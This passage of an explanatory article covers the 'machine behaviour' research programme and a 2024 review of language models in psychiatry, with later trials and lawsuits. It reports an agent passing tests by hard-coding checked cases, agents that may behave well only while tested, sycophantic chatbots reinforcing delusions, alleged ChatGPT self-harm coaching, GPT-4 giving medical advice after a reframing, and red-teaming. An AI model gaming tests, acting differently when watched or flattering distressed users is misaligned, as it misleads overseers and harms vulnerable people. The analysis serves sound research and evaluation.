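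This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it by retraining the models on balanced data. The following year, the same team's *SensitiveLoss* (Serna, Morales and colleagues, 2020) examined three models using photographs of 64,000 people and proposed a training method to make face recognition both fairer and more accurate. The error rates in the table are for models from the 2010s and shouldn't be taken as estimates for current software.

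### Was the field new?

Most of the methods in "Machine behaviour" were old. The article opens with Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer who discussed a science of artificial things in 1969. According to *AI Evaluation* (2014), researchers turn to black-box testing when AI systems become too complex to analyse from within. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues point out in *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) that sociologists also had several ways of treating people and machines as parts of one system. One is actor-network theory, which counts objects as well as people among the participants in social life.

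Rahwan and Obradovich didn't claim to have invented these methods. Rahwan told Information Age that economists and political scientists were already studying AI, but "largely in silos". The objection is right about the methods, but the article was mainly meant to give these scattered researchers a common name and set of questions.

The article had some success in this. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) recommends it as a "landmark", and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) begins its chapter on behaviour with it. But the article offered a name and a list of questions rather than findings. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) builds on it but describes it and similar works as "largely conceptual or programmatic".

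Zhang and colleagues update the programme for agents, which combine a language model with memory, planning and tools. They argue that researchers have to study the whole agent in its surroundings, because the model alone doesn't determine how the agent behaves. They keep the three scales but explain the behaviour of single agents by their traits, the rules and culture around them, and the feedback they receive. This suits agents that adapt as they work, but it leaves less room for Tinbergen's question about function, including why a company might profit from an agent's bad habits.

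The survey by Zhang and colleagues also shows how hard it is to compare machines with people. It cites the same study first as evidence that emotions affect language models' decisions much as they affect people's, and later as evidence that many models have emotional tendencies unlike people's. Both could be true of different models or tasks, but then calling models "human-like" isn't very informative. The 2019 article had warned against treating machines too much like people or animals.

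### What a test can predict

A more serious objection is that a system's behaviour in a test may be a poor guide to what it will do elsewhere. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, give the example of two agents asked to fix a faulty program. One corrects the underlying error, while the other writes special answers for the cases the test checks. Both pass, but the second program will fail as soon as a user does something the test didn't cover.

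Cherep and colleagues express the problem formally. Let *M* be a system's score and *φ* the property that matters, such as reliability. If systems *A* and *B* have *M(A) = M(B)* but *φ(A) ≠ φ(B)*, the score can't identify the property. A good behavioural test has to give different results whenever *φ* differs.

Real machines have this problem too. Cherep and colleagues describe research on simulated walking robots in which a very simple controller was competitive with ones that had learned to walk by trial and error. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers performed much worse, but the simple one kept working because it didn't use the sensors.

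In that case, the answer was to test the machines under more conditions, as Rahwan and colleagues also recommended in 2019. Cherep and colleagues have since done this with AI agents that shop online. They intercepted web pages and changed prices, ratings and other details before the agents saw them, much as a researcher changes the name on a CV. The agents were far more sensitive to all of these details than human shoppers were.

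But more testing can't remove the problem entirely. To know that a test satisfies the formal definition, a researcher would already need to know how the systems differ in the property that matters. The researcher can't know this when that property is how the systems will act in situations nobody has tried. An agent that can recognise a test might also behave well only while being tested.

Looking inside the system can help, and the programme has never ruled it out. According to the TuringBox website, researchers could study machines "without necessarily appealing to" their inner workings, but the *Nature* article made mechanism one of its four questions and called for more work on it. Cherep and colleagues argue that studying a model's internal workings can provide strong evidence of what causes a particular output, but that researchers find it hard to turn such evidence into general predictions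 about behaviour. They suggest using behavioural tests to find a pattern and then looking inside the model to explain it, which is roughly what Serna and colleagues had done with faces.

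## Language models and mental health

At the Laureate Institute, Obradovich brought his interest in how AI systems behave to psychiatry. *Opportunities and risks of large language models in psychiatry* (Obradovich, Khalsa and colleagues, 2024) reviews what LLMs might do for patients, clinicians and the public. Obradovich was the first of seven authors and Paulus the last. The others included the psychiatrists Roy Perlis and Olusola Ajilore, and Jina Suh of Microsoft Research. The review presents their joint positions, but its warnings about whole populations are closest to Obradovich's earlier work, and some of the main clinical evidence came from Perlis and Ajilore.

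### Why psychiatry depends on language

Psychiatrists mostly rely on what patients say and how they say it, whereas a doctor can see a broken leg on an X-ray. Some mental illnesses change the way people talk, and much of the treatment is conversation. Obradovich and colleagues therefore thought LLMs could help at nearly every stage of care. A model might write up a therapy session, estimate how severe an illness is, suggest a diagnosis or a drug, or guide a patient through therapeutic exercises.

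LLMs can do this because they produce a likely continuation of whatever text a user supplies, but that continuation may be false. The same process that produces a convincing clinical note can produce a convincing reference to an article that doesn't exist, and in 2024 the authors saw no clear way to prevent false answers. They also worried that a model might not recognise the urgency when someone mentions self-harm, and that clinicians might come to depend on LLMs.

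Much of their evidence for the benefits was preliminary. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, for instance, had found no significant difference between a model's and human assessors' ratings of patients' psychiatric functioning. This does not show that the two are equally good, because a study can miss a real difference.

Ajilore had helped test LUMEN, a voice coach on Amazon's Alexa that teaches people to solve problems in their lives. In a small trial, researchers randomly assigned people with mild to moderate depression or anxiety to eight sessions or a waiting list. The coached group's symptoms improved modestly compared with those of the waiting-list group. The trial tested Alexa's language software rather than an LLM. In November 2023, Ajilore and colleagues built a version with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in under an hour. Users could talk to it more naturally, but its makers had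 less control over its replies.

### Choosing a drug

The review's most informative numbers come from two tests of whether GPT-4 could choose psychiatric drugs. In *Application of GPT-4 to select next-step antidepressant treatment in major depression*, Perlis (2023) gave the model descriptions of ten patients whose first antidepressant hadn't worked. Perlis ran each case five times, and GPT-4 rated a list of drugs that experienced clinicians had already judged.

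GPT-4 put an optimal drug among its best choices in 38 of the 50 answers (76 percent), but it also rated a poor or risky drug as good or best in 24 (48 percent). The answers covered only ten cases, and GPT-4 found an optimal drug every time for seven of them and never for two. Clinicians in an earlier survey chose an optimal drug 36 percent of the time for the same cases, although the comparison may favor GPT-4 because it could rate several drugs as best.

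Some of the errors were dangerous. In one run, GPT-4's output included a warning that bupropion can make seizures more likely in a patient with a history of them, but still listed the drug as a good option. The model also listed drug interactions that don't exist. At first it refused to give medical advice, but it gave some once Perlis said the question wasn't for clinical use.

In *Clinical decision support for bipolar depression using large language models* (2024), Perlis, Goldberg and colleagues then tested adding official treatment guidelines to the model's instructions. They wrote descriptions of 50 patients and asked the model to rank the five best drugs for each. Three specialists set the standard for correct answers, and 27 other clinicians did the same task as the model.

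| | Ranked the optimal drug first | Included a poor or risky drug |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with guidelines | 50.8% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 23.4% | 10.8% |
| Clinicians | 23% | 22–24% |

The guidelines more than doubled the share of optimal first choices. The table doesn't support Obradovich and colleagues' statement that poor suggestions also became less common. The difference between 12.0 and 10.8 percent is small enough to be chance, although the unaided model sometimes made two poor suggestions for one patient and the guided model never did. Both rates are far below the 48 percent in the earlier test, but that test involved a different illness, different patients and an earlier version of GPT-4. The specialists agreed with each other only slightly, so the "optimal" drug was their average preference rather than a proven best treatment.

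Perlis and colleagues also varied the patients' race and gender, much as Obradovich had suggested varying the names on CVs. When given guidelines, GPT-4 ranked the optimal drug first for 53.2 percent of white men and 48.4 percent of black women. The gap was statistically significant, but the researchers saw no obvious reason for the guidelines to cause it and thought it might be a false positive.

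### Jobs and human company

LLMs could also affect people who never see a psychiatrist. Obradovich and colleagues warned that if LLMs replace many workers quickly, mental health could decline as it did in past economic downturns. They said clinicians should prepare for this, but didn't estimate how many jobs might be lost or how much distress would follow. Past recessions may also be a poor guide, because jobs usually return after a recession but might not return once software has taken them over.

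In January 2024, Obradovich, Johnson and Paulus discussed the problems AI could create for managing psychiatric research and care in *Managerial and Organizational Challenges in the Age of AI*. The May review cites this article and gives the example of a model that Jiang and colleagues trained on clinical notes from a New York hospital system. The model predicted which patients would return, how long they would stay and whether insurers would refuse to pay. A hospital could use these predictions to schedule staff, order supplies or look for charitable funds, and could eventually let the model make some of these decisions. An error could then disrupt a whole ward as well as one patient's treatment.

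The authors also warned that chatbots could take the place of human company. LLMs usually have a warm tone, perhaps because companies developed them for uses such as customer service. A user might find it easier to talk to a pleasant chatbot that remembers details of their life than to other people, and gradually see less of them. Companies could make this worse by designing chatbots to hold users' attention for as long as possible.

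The evidence for this came mainly from social media. Facebook reached American colleges at different times, so researchers could compare students who had access with students who didn't yet. They found signs that Facebook harmed well-being. Obradovich and colleagues thought LLMs could do similar or greater harm because they reply instantly and adapt to each user. The analogy is imperfect because social media can make people unhappy by leading them to compare themselves with their friends, which a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't do.

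The authors accepted that the effect could also be the opposite, since a chatbot can help a lonely person find local activities. The effect depends largely on whether the user would otherwise be talking to a friend or to nobody. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, in *AI and Mental Health Care*, cites a study in which 63 percent of US college students said that AI companions had reduced their loneliness or anxiety. Such answers can't show whether the students also spent less time with other people.

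### A clinician's values

The review comes closest to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, in a short passage about values. Obradovich and colleagues argued that LLMs inevitably express values when they communicate, and that these may differ from the user's. Clinicians are supposed to follow the principle of beneficence, promoting people's welfare and reducing their suffering. The researchers wrote that whether a particular model behaves this way "remains an empirical question".

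A company can train a model to be caring, and the model can describe itself as caring, but researchers still have to observe how it treats people in distress. "Machine behaviour", which the review cites elsewhere, takes this approach.

The paper didn't propose a specific test, and designing one would be hard, partly because what users want can conflict with what is good for them. Someone with an eating disorder might ask for a very strict diet. A model that adopted the user's values would provide it, but a good clinician wouldn't.

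Agreement can also do harm that a test rating each reply for kindness would miss. *Millions Already Turn to AI for Therapy. Is It Safe?* (Eck, 2026) reports that chatbots' supportive manner often turns into sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, and that researchers have linked repeated affirmation to delusions. The 2024 review did mention people with thought disorders, but the risk it described was that nonsensical or fanciful answers would confuse them. The psychiatrist John Torous told Eck that public debate has mostly ignored whether people who develop such delusions were already prone to mental illness.

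### Trials, monitoring and red-teaming

Obradovich and his colleagues proposed testing mental health AI systems in phases, as companies test drugs. Drug developers start with small safety studies, move on to larger trials of whether the treatment works, and keep watching for harm once it is on sale. Obradovich and his colleagues also wanted clinicians to help monitor LLMs in use, and said the models couldn't replace professional help.

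They considered red-teaming perhaps the most important form of human oversight. In one automated version, software writes hostile prompts and developers retrain the model on the results. This had reduced safety violations by up to 85 percent. But red-teaming had neglected psychiatry. The authors wanted it to include clinicians, people who had experienced mental illness, family members and policymakers. A former patient might see harm in a reply that an engineer would find harmless.

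Drugs are an imperfect model for this because a pill stays the same after approval, while a company can change an LLM at any time. People also already use general chatbots for emotional support, whether or not anyone has tested them for it. The authors wrote that "effective regulation remains an aspiration rather than a reality". In January 2026, according to Eck, the US Food and Drug Administration clarified how companies can present their products as wellness aids and so avoid regulation as medical devices. Torous feared that this would help companies escape responsibility for harm.

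Obradovich had doubted companies' voluntary promises before. In *Beware corporate 'machinewashing' of AI*, a Boston Globe article written after the 2018 US elections, he, Powers and colleagues compared some technology companies' ethics campaigns to advertisements in which polluters had posed as friends of the environment. MIT News summarised the article as a call for independent oversight. The psychiatry review is milder. It supports including outsiders in red-teaming but doesn't specify who should make companies admit them or publish their findings. Obradovich does not seem to have taken a public position on whether AI could cause a global catastrophe.

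### Evidence since 2024

In March 2025, Nicholas Jacobson and his team at Dartmouth published the kind of trial that the review had called for. They tested Therabot, a generative AI chatbot they had trained on established psychotherapy methods, on 210 people with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. The researchers randomly chose 106 to use it for four weeks, and the other 104 had no access. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial*, users' depression symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent and their anxiety symptoms by 31 percent, and their concerns related to eating disorders fell by 19 percent.

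This is much better evidence than the review had in 2024, but the percentages include any improvement that users would have made without Therabot. The trial also compared the chatbot with no chatbot, so it can't show whether Therabot works as well as a therapist or better than ChatGPT. Jacobson's lab had been developing Therabot since 2019, so the result is little reassurance about a chatbot built in an hour. The researchers also cautioned that systems like Therabot can be dangerous in a crisis without clinicians' oversight.

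Torous told Eck that smaller models specialised for mental health currently have no meaningful advantage in safety or performance over larger general ones, although Therabot's success might suggest that specialised training makes chatbots safer. The 2024 review recommended exploring such training with clinicians' guidance.

The evidence on general models is still mostly indirect. In *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, Leung, Johnson and colleagues (2026) found 66 studies of these models. Of these, 37 used invented cases or simulations, and only seven collected new data from live use. The evidence was strongest for summarising sessions and extracting information from notes. Leung and colleagues rated the evidence for every other task, including diagnosis and treatment, as low in certainty, and concluded that the models weren't ready for routine unsupervised use.

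In four pooled screening studies, GPT-4 detected 83 percent of people with conditions such as depression or a risk of suicide, and correctly cleared 77 percent of those without them. At these rates, if 100 out of 1,000 people had depression, the model would find 83 of them but wrongly flag 207 of the other 900. The studies varied so much that the detection rate in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 100 percent. Few of the 66 studies in the review tested the newest models, so current systems may do better.

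Some evidence supports the review's warning about missed crises. Leung and colleagues describe simulations in which models were slow to direct suicidal users to help, and others in which models had trouble distinguishing intermediate levels of suicide risk. Such failures could affect many people. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that more than a million ChatGPT users a week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicide planning. This figure indicates how many people in danger turn to ChatGPT, but not whether ChatGPT makes them better or worse.

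US states are now making similar accusations in court. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed on 14 October (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The eight allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with parents or friends (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). If true, this resembles the loss of human company that Obradovich and his co-authors feared.

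No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for young users and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average could still include a small group of very heavy users, who would be most at risk if the review's claims are correct. The states are suing under consumer protection laws, so a court could decide whether OpenAI misled its customers without determining how chatbots affect mental health in general. The cases might also end without a ruling, as a trial of Meta over teenagers' use of social media did in August 2026, when the company agreed to an $18 billion settlement.
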